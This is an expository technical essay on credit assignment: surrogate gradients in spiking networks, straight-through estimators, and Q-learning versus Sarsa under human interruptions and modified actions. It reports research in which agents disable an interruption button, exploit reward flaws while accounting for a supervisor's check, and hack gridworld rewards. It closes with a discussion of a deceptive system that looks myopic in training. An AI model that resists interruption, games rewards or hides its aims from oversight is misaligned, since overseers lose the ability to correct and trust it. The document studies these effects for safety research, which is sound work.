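A surrogate gradient replaces the missing slope with an invented one, but only when errors travel backwards. In the forward pass, the unit still either fires or stays silent. With potential $u$, threshold $\theta$ and output $S$, a common choice is

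$$S=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{if } u<\theta\end{cases}\ \ \text{(forward)},\qquad \frac{dS}{du}\leftarrow\frac{1}{(1+\beta\,|u-\theta|)^2}\ \ \text{(backward)}.$$

The backward formula is the rescaled slope of a smooth curve called the fast sigmoid, and $\beta$ sets the curve's steepness. A steep surrogate (large $\beta$) gives credit almost only to units close to their threshold, while a shallow one also gives credit to units far from it.

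The straight-through estimator is simpler still. It treats the rounding function $Q$ as if it passed its input on unchanged, so it replaces the slope $dQ/du$ with 1. (The fast-sigmoid surrogate does the same when $\beta=0$.) For networks with quantized weights, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*, write the resulting update as

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\,\nabla f\big(Q(u_t)\big),$$

where $f$ is the loss and $u$ is now an unrounded copy of the weights. Each step computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the unrounded ones. Small changes build up in $u$ until a rounded weight flips.

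According to *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021), assigning credit only when a unit fires would give an unbiased estimate of the gradient but could never get a silent unit to fire. A surrogate gradient can, though it introduces some bias.

### One update with different slopes

Suppose a spiking unit with a threshold of 1 receives an input of 1 through a weight of 1.5 and feeds the network's output through a weight of 1. The unit fires, so the network outputs 1. If the target is 3, the error is 2. The output weight's credit is the error times the unit's output, 2 × 1 = 2, whichever surrogate is used. The input weight's credit also depends on the surrogate's slope at 0.5 above the threshold.

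| Slope in the backward pass | Its value here | Credit to input weight | Credit to output weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True derivative | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast sigmoid, $\beta=10$ | 0.028 | 0.056 | 2 |
| Fast sigmoid, $\beta=1$ | 0.444 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Straight-through | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 cuts the input weight's credit by a factor of 16. In a chain of three spiking units, each 0.5 from its threshold, the same change would cut the first weight's credit by a factor of 16³, or about 4,000.

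The slope also divides credit between units in the same layer, which can decide which cue a network uses. For example, suppose two silent units each have a threshold of 1 and feed the output through a weight of 1, and the target is 1. Unit A receives the intended evidence, an input of 1 through a weight of 0.8, so its potential is 0.8. Unit B receives a shortcut, an input of 2 through a weight of 0.25, so its potential is 0.5. Neither unit is firing, so the output weights don't change, and training in very small steps raises only the two potentials. Unit B has the stronger input, but unit A is closer to its threshold, where the surrogate is larger.

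With $\beta=1$, unit B reaches its threshold first, at time 0.20 compared with 0.24 for unit A. With $\beta=10$, unit A reaches its threshold first, at 0.87 compared with 1.79 for unit B. As soon as one unit fires, the output is correct and training stops. Both networks started from the same weights and fit the same example, but if the intended evidence later appears without the shortcut, the network trained with $\beta=10$ outputs 1 and the one trained with $\beta=1$ outputs 0.

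The switch happens at a $\beta$ just under 2. Steep surrogates favor whichever unit is already close to firing, and shallow ones favor strong inputs, so swapping the two cues would reverse the result. If the optimizer were sign descent, both weights would move at the same speed whatever the surrogate, and unit A would always win.

### An update that is not the gradient of a loss

*Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) shows that the surrogate slope can be exactly right for a single unit that fires at random. If the unit's firing probability rises smoothly with its potential, the slope of that probability curve is the true derivative of the unit's average output. In networks with several layers of such units, the same choice matches an established but biased approximation to the gradient. Most spiking networks,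 however, are deterministic. The matching surrogate for a deterministic unit would be infinitely steep, and very steep surrogates make training unstable, so in practice people choose a slope that the theory does not provide.

For deterministic networks, Gygax and Zenke asked whether the surrogate update might still be the gradient of some other loss. A true gradient must sum to zero along any closed path through the space of weights, because the loss returns to its starting value. They followed a circular path for a network with five weights. The true derivatives of a smooth version of the network summed to zero, but the surrogate derivatives did not. So a surrogate update is not, in general, the gradient of any loss.

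A surrogate gradient can even have the wrong sign. Gygax and Zenke show this in the same small network, using smooth but very steep units so that a true derivative exists for comparison. Increasing the first weight raises the output through one path and lowers it through another. With their chosen weights, the lowering path is almost saturated, so the net effect is to raise the output. A surrogate a quarter as steep as the real units overestimates the response of the lowering path and gives it more credit than the raising path, so the update pushes the weight in the wrong direction.

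Surrogate training therefore settles where the surrogate gradients sum to zero, which need not be a minimum of the loss. Gygax and Zenke say that it generally lowers the loss but may not find even a local minimum. They also cite work by Yin and others on networks with a single nonlinear layer or with units quantized to several levels. In these networks, training with the straight-through estimator could move away from certain minima, while surrogates shaped like the derivative of a ReLU gave useful updates. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged.

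So the surrogate can influence the outcome both by selecting among tied solutions and by changing the fixed points. Under squared error, different fixed points matter only where the network cannot fit every example, as with feedback alignment in a narrow network. Exact gradient descent is not a useful baseline because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so nearly every setting of the weights is a fixed point.

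### Where straight-through training settles

Training with a surrogate gradient can settle in the wrong place even with a single quantized weight. Suppose the weight can only be 0 or 1, the network outputs the weight itself, and the target is always 0.1. When the rounded weight is 0, the unrounded copy rises by 0.1 times the learning rate, and when it is 1, the copy falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. The copy ends up hovering around the rounding threshold, so the weight is 0 nine-tenths of the time and 1 the rest. Its average is exactly 0.1, but the mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.01 if the weight stayed at 0.

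In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) find the same behavior in a linear model with very many quantized weights. Suppose the ideal weight lies a fraction $p$ of the way between two neighboring allowed values a distance $\Delta$ apart. With a small learning rate, long training leaves an extra error proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$. If all the true weights are equal, rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value would leave only $\Delta^2\min(p,1-p)^2$, which is smaller unless $p$ is 0, ½ or 1.

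Ichikawa and colleagues also find that the error on new data plateaus and then drops sharply. The timing depends on the range of allowed values, and a very narrow range slows learning and raises the final error. This is an effect of the quantizer, which is part of the network, so we can't infer from it what a different surrogate would do.

Jin and colleagues give a more favorable account of the straight-through estimator. They object to its usual justification, since a slope known to be zero doesn't need to be approximated. But they show that the estimator is the limiting form of a method that minimizes the loss plus a convex penalty, which draws the weights towards the allowed values. They prove that this other method converges for convex losses. On this view, the invented slope acts like an extra penalty that favors certain weights, even though the loss doesn't explicitly include one.

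In one special case, straight-through training descends a loss, though not the network's own. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) studies a two-layer classifier whose hidden units output 0 or 1 and whose output weights are fixed. If the trainable weights start at zero, every hidden unit's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector $u$. If the network is also wide enough, each update adds $y\,x$, scaled by the learning rate, to $u$ when the network misclassifies example $x$ with label $y$ or gives no answer, and otherwise leaves $u$ unchanged. This is the perceptron rule for training linear classifiers, which descends the convex loss $\max(0,\,-y\,u^{\top}x)$.

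This network therefore learns only a straight boundary, however wide it is, although other weights would give it a bent one. If the shortcut needs a straight boundary and the intended feature needs a bent one, the network can learn only the shortcut. The zero start probably contributes more to this than the straight-through slope, because the weights would also stay multiples of one vector under any surrogate that is symmetric around the threshold. In the earlier example with the input $(3;\,1,1,1,1)$, $u$ is a multiple of $x$ after one update, so the network follows the shortcut, as gradient descent did.

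Ying also constructs something close to a test on conflict inputs. Two training sets differ only in their first example, which contains a different cue in each set. The other examples contain both cues equally. Each classifier updates only on the first example, because it gets all the others right. On a test input where the cues point in opposite directions, the two classifiers give opposite answers. Both use the same surrogate, so the result shows how easily the data can break a tie between cues, but it doesn't show that the credit assignment rule can do so.

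### What wide networks learn between the training points

For very wide networks, theory can predict the learned function itself. The *neural tangent kernel* $K(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the network's output on input $x$. In a wide enough network the kernel hardly changes during training. With squared error, the average prediction of fully trained networks with different random starts is then

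$$m(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. In plain words, the network passes the training answers on to new inputs according to how similar the kernel makes them, adjusted so that the training examples themselves come out exactly right.

Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, derive a version of the neural tangent kernel that includes the surrogate derivative. Changing the surrogate generally changes the kernel and therefore the network's predictions between the training points, though the network still fits those points perfectly. The surrogate's size matters as well as its shape, because the kernel is the sum of a part from the last layer and a part from earlier layers, and the surrogate multiplies only the second part. Doubling the surrogate therefore gives the earlier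 layers more influence over which inputs count as similar. If training instead uses the units' true derivatives and the units approach a hard step, the learned function fits the training points but is zero everywhere else.

To test the theory, Eilers and colleagues trained 500 networks with two hidden layers of all-or-nothing units on 15 points around a circle. The average learned function was close to the theory's prediction with 500 units per layer, and agreement was already good with 100. Their proof about training covers only units that have a derivative, so for units whose output jumps, like these, they support the theory with simulations and a heuristic argument.

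This is good theoretical evidence that a surrogate can select among equally good solutions, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Eilers and colleagues leave open how the learned functions differ between surrogates. The theory also assumes very wide, randomly initialized networks whose hidden features barely change during training, so it provides little evidence about networks that learn new features.

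### Slope and scale in trained networks

In *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, Zenke and Vogels (2021) compared surrogates in spiking networks on a range of classification problems. Performance was robust to the surrogate's shape but could depend substantially on its scale. This fits the table above, where the surrogate's size at the unit's potential sets the balance of credit between layers. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) compared three shapes at the same scale setting and found that a moderate steepness gave the fastest and most stable learning with each shape.

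Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, studied both update direction and training success. They first measured gradients in a network with four layers of 64 units, using fast-sigmoid slopes from 1 to 100 and averaging over 100 runs. Shallow slopes produced larger gradients in the layers far from the output, but the gradients there were nearly at right angles to those computed with a slope of 100.

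Van den Berghe and colleagues describe the shallow updates in these layers as essentially random. But the slope-100 gradient is itself a surrogate, which they used because no true gradient exists. The measurement shows that two surrogates can produce almost completely different updates for the same layer, but not which of them is wrong.

They then trained a spiking controller to hold a small simulated drone at a target position. The controller had 18 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and four motor outputs. They compared fixed slopes of 2, 50 and 100 with two schedules, one that steepened the slope over time and one that adjusted it according to the reward. When the controller learned by imitating recorded flights, the slope had little effect on the speed of learning or on final performance. When it learned by reinforcement from its own flights, shallow or scheduled slopes improved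 performance by a factor of 2.1. The controller needed 4.5 times as many training rounds to reach a reward of 100 with steep slopes as with scheduled ones.

Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because noisier updates make the drone try more varied behavior. That explanation is plausible, since the slope hardly mattered for the imitating controllers, which all learned from the same recordings. It also means that much of the effect in reinforcement learning may come from the experience each controller collected, and only indirectly from how the rule assigned credit. Results also varied more from run to run with shallow slopes.

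### Which functions a spiking network finds easy

Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, measured inductive bias more directly. They used a second network, the meta-learner, to generate labels for a set of inputs. The network under study trained on about 30 of the labeled inputs and then predicted the labels of the others. The meta-learner adjusted its labels to make those predictions as accurate as possible, with a penalty that stopped it from giving every input the same label. The final labels therefore described a function that the network under study generalizes easily.

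One of the networks Dorrell and colleagues studied was a spiking model of how an animal compares the timing of sounds at its two ears, which was trained with surrogate gradients. They looked for three functions, each unrelated to the ones before. The easiest were low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the timing difference changes, and the network fitted each successive function less well. This looks like the simplicity bias of ordinary networks, but the study didn't compare surrogates, so we can't tell what the surrogate gradient contributed.

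Zenke and Vogels measured accuracy, Van den Berghe and colleagues measured gradient directions and reward, and Dorrell and colleagues measured ease of learning, but none of them measured goals. A drone controller that earns more reward than others may have the same goal and simply fly better.

Dorrell and colleagues' meta-learner could help build a test on conflict inputs, because it can also search for labels that one network generalizes well and another badly when the two differ in a single design choice, such as the learning rule. An experimenter could use it to compare two surrogate slopes and find the functions on which the choice of slope matters most, then make one of those functions the intended feature and another the shortcut. Dorrell and colleagues warn that the search is hard to make reliable when the two networks are similar, and networks that differ only in their surrogate may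 well be similar.

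## Why Q-learning, Sarsa and evolution strategies can learn different policies from the same rewards

Random feedback and surrogate slopes change how an error reaches the weights. In reinforcement learning, the credit assignment rule also determines which later rewards an action gets credit for. The classic methods Q-learning and Sarsa assign this credit differently, and their agents can learn different policies however long they train.

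### Two updates that differ in one term

Both methods learn *action values*. The value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on. In the simplest version, the estimates sit in a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. Q-learning then makes the update

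$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

and Sarsa makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Both updates move the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent really does. Sarsa uses the value of the next action in the record.

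In both Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally picks a random one to explore. If it always took the highest-value action, the two updates would be identical. They differ when something makes the agent take a different action from the one it chose.

### A robot with a faulty motor

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by a detour, which gives a reward of 5, or by a path along an edge. On the edge path, driving forward gives a reward of 10, and moving sideways sends the robot over the edge, for a reward of -100. The robot always chooses to drive forward on this path, but with probability 0.2 its motor slips and moves it sideways. The training record shows what the motor did. Rewards are not discounted.

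Both methods learn the same values for the two movements on the edge path, 10 for forward and −100 for sideways, but they value the earlier decision to take that path differently. Q-learning uses the larger of the two values, 10, so the robot takes the edge path. Sarsa averages over the movements that actually followed, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, so the robot takes the detour.

The Q-learning robot loses 12 per trip on average, and more training doesn't help. Each fall updates the table's value for moving sideways, which is already low, but doesn't lower the value of choosing the path where the robot fell.

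Differences in exploration can't explain this result. If both methods learn from the same fixed record of 100 trips along the edge, 80 successful and 20 ending in a fall, they still value the edge path at 10 and −12 respectively. Each value is the fixed point of its own update rule, so continuing to train a finished table with the other rule would change its value for the edge path and reverse the robot's choice.

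Sarsa values the edge path at $10 - 110p$, where $p$ is the probability that the motor slips, so both robots take that path if $p$ is below about 4.5%. Neither rule is better in general. If someone repairs the motor after training, the Q-learning robot already has the best policy, while the Sarsa robot keeps taking the detour until further training corrects it.

### Human interruptions as modified actions

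*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem with a human operator in place of the faulty motor. In the example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the robot treats these shutdowns as ordinary events when it learns, it has a reason to stay inside, even though the designers gave it the correct rewards.

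Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior rather than as an event in its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act in the way that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property, provided the interruptions allow enough exploration, and that Sarsa does not.

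In their counterexample for Sarsa, one course of action is worth 2 without interruptions, and another, which avoids interruptions, is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the second. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When an operator overrides the agent, the update uses a next action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

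*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) traces the difference to the information each update uses. It calls a learning rule *neutral* if, given the situation, the action and the current values, neither the rule nor its data depend on interruptions. Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Sarsa is not, because it also uses the next action, which an interruption can change.

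A neutral rule has the same fixed points with and without interruptions. Interruptions can still influence which fixed point the agent reaches if there are several, because they affect how often it visits each situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues also show that neutrality is not enough when several agents learn at once and each tracks only its own actions, because each learns from the others' interrupted behavior.

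*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the Q-learning and Sarsa updates in neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The agents moved around grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. In one grid, an agent could drink whisky worth 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but 90% of its moves would then be random, which made the gold hard to reach. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent that learns action values, and changed only its update. It drank the whisky when trained with the Q-learning update and walked around the whisky when trained with the Sarsa update.

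Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before using an estimated value, and this setting mattered too. Leike and colleagues turned it off because, with three steps, the Q-learning agent also quickly learned to avoid the whisky, probably because the extra rewards come from moves the agent actually made, including the random ones.

In another grid, the route to the goal led through a cell where the agent had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. By taking a longer route, the agent could press a button that disabled the interruptions. A policy-gradient agent called A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow with the Q-learning update did not. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the update rule, because A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways.

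### Four objectives that usually agree

Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns about the policy the agent follows. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain their results. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the distinction does not predict which agents respond to modified actions.

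They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, the rewards and the discount factor. They add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent ends up taking action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Normally this is $\pi(a \mid s)$. For the robot on the edge path, it is 0.8 for forward and 0.2 for sideways, although the policy always chooses forward.

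Langlois and Everitt call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The modification can represent a human override, a safety constraint, damaged hardware, exploration noise or the errors from compressing a network. The modification can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a network before letting it act.

The standard reinforcement learning objectives all lead to optimal policies for the same environment, but modified versions can lead to different policies.

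*Reward maximization* means choosing the policy with the highest average return, even if its chosen actions are modified before they are carried out. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by randomly perturbing a policy's weights and moving towards the versions that scored well. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that the policies that maximize reward in this sense are the best policies for the environment with the modifications included.

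*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires the values to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big]$$

and the agent to choose the action with the highest value. Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and the average runs over the situations $s'$ that may follow. Since $P_A$ does not appear, the second proposition follows at once: the solutions are the optimal policies for the same environment without modifications.

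Sarsa's objective replaces the maximum with an average over next actions, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways to take this average. The *virtual policy value* draws the next action from the agent's policy $\pi$, like the repaired Sarsa of Orseau and Armstrong. This objective has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, by the third proposition. The *empirical policy value* draws the next action from $P_A$, as ordinary Sarsa does when the record contains the actions the agent actually took.

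According to the fourth proposition, the empirical values for any fixed policy are correct if the current action is carried out as chosen and only later actions are subject to modification. The agent then picks the action with the highest value, so it accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one.

In a one-step version of the robot example, suppose the reward is 10 for running, 5 for walking and −100 for falling, and the motor turns running into falling with probability 0.2. The record lists the falls separately, so it gives running a value of 10. Both forms of Sarsa and Q-learning therefore choose to run. Only reward maximization compares the average rewards of the two choices, −12 for choosing to run and 5 for choosing to walk, and chooses to walk.

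| Learning rule | Accounts for changes to the current action | Accounts for changes to later actions | Route with the faulty motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Edge |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Edge |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | Detour |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Detour |

The policy an algorithm learns depends on whether, and where, $P_A$ enters its objective, not on whether it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but learns the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy but learn different policies in the one-step example.

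Langlois and Everitt also prove that learning reaches these solutions when the values are stored in a table. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified environment if the agent takes every action in every situation infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Both forms of Sarsa also require the agent to gradually stop exploring. The first condition can be harder to meet than usual because modifications may prevent the agent from ever taking some actions.

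Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if its objective has a solution, which is not guaranteed. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the modification applies only when the policy chooses a particular action with certainty. At any lower probability, that action has the highest value, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the modification lowers the action's value to −0.8, while another action is worth 2. The objective therefore has no solution, because no policy is optimal under the action values it produces.

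### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested all four rules on simplified versions of the two grids, with at least ten runs of each. For evolution strategies, they used an algorithm designed for noisy scores. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and did not press the off-switch button. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky and pressed the button. Virtual Sarsa was the least stable in the off-switch grid, where individual runs fluctuated between pressing the button and ignoring it, probably because the step size stayed fixed.

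Each rule therefore did what the designers wanted in one grid and failed in the other. An agent should take the whisky's effects into account but ignore human interruptions, and none of the rules makes this distinction. The experimenter can make it by deciding what to record. If the record shows the action the agent chose, the modification becomes part of the environment and Q-learning takes it into account. In the faulty-motor example, choosing forward on the edge path would then have a value of −12, so the Q-learning robot would take the detour. This works only if the modification depends on the chosen action and not on the rest of the policy.

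In a third experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and got the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In both tasks, exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more than doing the task properly. A supervisor aborted the real task, deducting 3 points, if a simulation of the policy showed it exploiting the flaw. Within each rule, all 100 runs produced the same policy.

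Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real task and attempt to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor stopped them. This policy's average reward, calculated from the rewards and probabilities, is −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chose the unsupervised simulated task and earned 0.6 on average. Evolution strategies found a policy that fully accounted for the supervisor's check and earned 2.7, compared with 1.8 for choosing the real task and doing it properly. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

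All four rules produced policies that would have exploited the flaw in the reward in the real task if allowed to. The choice of rule affected how the policies responded to supervision.

Leike and colleagues' tests of reward hacking support the same conclusion. In one, an agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn full reward by putting a bucket over its head, so that it saw no dry ones. In another, an agent steering a boat could earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by completing laps. Both A2C and Rainbow learned the unintended behavior in each test. Their results matched even in the boat test, where the rewards were equal and the choice of method could have determined which behavior the agent learned.

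### A proof about policies, with a question about goals

These results are the clearest evidence that a credit assignment rule can change what an agent pursues. The experiments with image classifiers showed differences in which features a network used, whereas here agents with the same rewards competently head for different places, and the theory predicts where each will go. The difference does not depend on stopping training early or on a particular starting point.

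One could object that the rules change the agent's assumptions rather than its goal. Both robots can be described as maximizing the same reward, with one acting as if its motor worked perfectly. Langlois and Everitt give a similar explanation, that efficient learning algorithms build in assumptions about the world and the resulting policies fit those assumptions even where they are false. We can't tell from behavior alone whether the goal or the assumptions changed. If a goal is whatever competent behavior serves, pressing the off-switch button counts as a subgoal that only some rules produce, but the final goal in that grid is the same for all of them.

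The proof also has a narrow scope, because the convergence theorems cover tables, not neural networks, where changing one value also changes others. The experiments used tables, other very small policies or small networks. Most importantly, the objectives agree when every action the agent chooses is carried out. During training, exploration noise can still make them differ because it also replaces some of the agent's preferred actions, but this effect disappears as the noise fades.

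*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem about environments that respond to the policy itself. In these environments, an agent that learns action values can't converge to a policy unless the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. For example, suppose an agent can take a box alone or take both the box and a separate prize of 1. The box contains 10 if the agent's policy is to take only the box, and is empty if its policy is to take both. The first policy earns 10 and the second earns 1. But an agent that usually takes only the box earns 11 when it occasionally takes both. Its action values then favor taking both, so it can't settle on the policy that earns 10, although a method that scores whole policies can.

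Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a value-based agent sometimes can't converge to any policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

A similar problem arose in one of the gridworlds, where an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and hides the reward in the other, so the agent has to choose at random. A2C learned to do this almost optimally. Rainbow, whose policy always takes the highest-valued action except when exploring, learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. This worked poorly once exploration had faded.

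### Does this apply to language models?

GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models, does not estimate the value of a next action, so the choice that separates Q-learning from Sarsa does not arise. It assigns credit to every token based on the score of the whole answer, so the credit reflects what actually happened after that token, including the effects of any modification.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a policy gradient learns when an outside controller overrides some of the agent's actions. Steps where the controller takes over completely contribute no gradient, and the other steps contribute the usual one. The policy may therefore remain unreliable in the situations where the controller takes over, because it isn't trained there. But earlier actions still get credit for the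 rewards that follow an override, so a policy-gradient agent with the faulty motor would learn to take the detour, as the Sarsa robot did.

The derivation assumes that the update uses the probability that the agent and controller together produced each action. Using the policy's own probability for an action it did not choose can give a different result. In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt offered agents three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that favored whichever options the policy made less likely. Evolution strategies learned to exploit this reversal and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the option with the highest reward and received −0.46. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, divided its choices almost evenly between the first two options and received −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation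 to future work. A likely cause is that the policy-gradient formula gives the true gradient of the return only if the policy itself sampled the recorded action.

In ordinary language-model training, each sampled token goes into the text unchanged, so the learning rules have no altered actions to treat differently. That could change if, for example, a filter replaced some of a model's tool calls before they ran. If the trainer recorded the model's own calls and treated the filter as part of the environment, the policy gradient would lead the model to adapt to the filter. If the trainer recorded the replacements as though the model had written them, the update would no longer follow the gradient of the true return.

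The general point carries over to language models, but the safe interruptibility of Q-learning does not. The derivation and the A2C agent that pressed the button suggest that policy-gradient training normally responds to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made to ignore interruptions. Leike and colleagues say that a simple modification is sometimes enough to do this for policy gradients, but they did not test one. None of these experiments trained a language model.

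## Blocking credit from later consequences

Q-learning and Sarsa estimate later rewards differently, but both pass credit for them back to earlier actions. A training rule can instead withhold some of that credit. Withholding it matters most for reward hacks that take several steps, because their early steps earn little or nothing by themselves.

### Discount factors and stop-gradients

The discount factor withholds credit according to delay. An action at step $t$ gets credit for

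$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for 35% of its size. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such training *myopic*.

A stop-gradient withholds credit according to the route by which an effect arrives. It tells the training software to treat some quantity as a constant, so no credit flows back through it. Suppose the weights $\theta$ affect a score in two ways, directly and by changing a later input. Write the score as $f(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ both equal $\theta$ but stand for the two routes, and let

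$$f(a,b) = 4b - (a-1)^2.$$

Training on the full gradient ends at $\theta = 3$, with a score of 8. With a stop-gradient on $b$, training ends at $\theta = 1$, with a score of 4. The second route still affects the score, but the gradient omits it. These are different fixed points, so if a network had already reached $\theta = 3$, further training with the stop-gradient would move it to $\theta = 1$.

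Dividing experience into episodes has a similar effect. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an episode as a period whose rewards supposedly depend only on actions within it. An action gets no credit for its effects on the next episode.

### A setup action and an exploit

Suppose an agent acts twice. Its first action can be honest work, which gives a reward of 1 now and leads to another 1 at the second step. Or it can be a setup action, which gives 0 now and leads to 10 at the second step through a flaw in the reward.

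| Credit given to the first action | Setup | Honest work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full return ($\gamma=1$) | 10 | 2 |
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.5$ | 5 | 1.5 |
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.1$ | 1 | 1.1 |
| Immediate reward only ($\gamma=0$) | 0 | 1 |

Training favors the setup whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/9. If the exploit's reward were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1/99, so discounting protects against an exploit only if the designer knows roughly how large its reward could be.

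In a policy-gradient method, the change reverses the sign of the update. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the average return is 6, so the setup has an advantage of +4 and honest work −4. When only immediate reward counts, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. The recorded episodes and the reward at each step are the same in both cases. (Some people would class the discount factor as part of the objective, but in the broad sense used here it belongs to the credit assignment rule.)

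Myopic training does not teach the agent to refuse the reward of 10. If the agent makes the setup by chance, the action that collects the 10 still gets full credit. Myopic training would also lead the agent to reject a legitimate investment that gave a reward of 0 now and 10 later.

### Partial agency

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski uses the term for systems that optimize through some of their effects and ignore others. His main example is a network that learns to predict the answers to a series of questions. Suppose a slightly wrong answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. The update from question 1 weakens whatever produced the wrong answer, but the update from question 2 strengthens whatever produced the answer to question 2, which need not be the part of the network that made that question easier.

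Some parts benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it, and Demski compares them to parasites. The manipulating part bears all of the loss but shares the benefit, so training tends to remove it. Manipulation could survive if the same weights both caused it and exploited it, but he considers that situation fragile. The network is therefore somewhat less accurate than it could be if it steered its later questions. This is desirable in a predictor, because its beliefs should fit the world and not the other way round.

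Demski suggests that learning produces partial agents by default, because it requires repeated trials with feedback and the boundaries between trials block credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits actions for their consequences within an episode, so it can train an agent to coordinate its actions over time, but only until the episode ends.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that a system with long-range aims could behave like a myopic one, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive. The commenter also thought that full agents might be simpler than partial ones, and so easier for training to find. Demski granted the point about simplicity, but replied that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators should eventually lose. This reply does not cover the deceptive system, which would not manipulate anything during training and so would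 not be penalized. In the essay, Demski acknowledges that a network could give myopic answers in training while having less myopic values.

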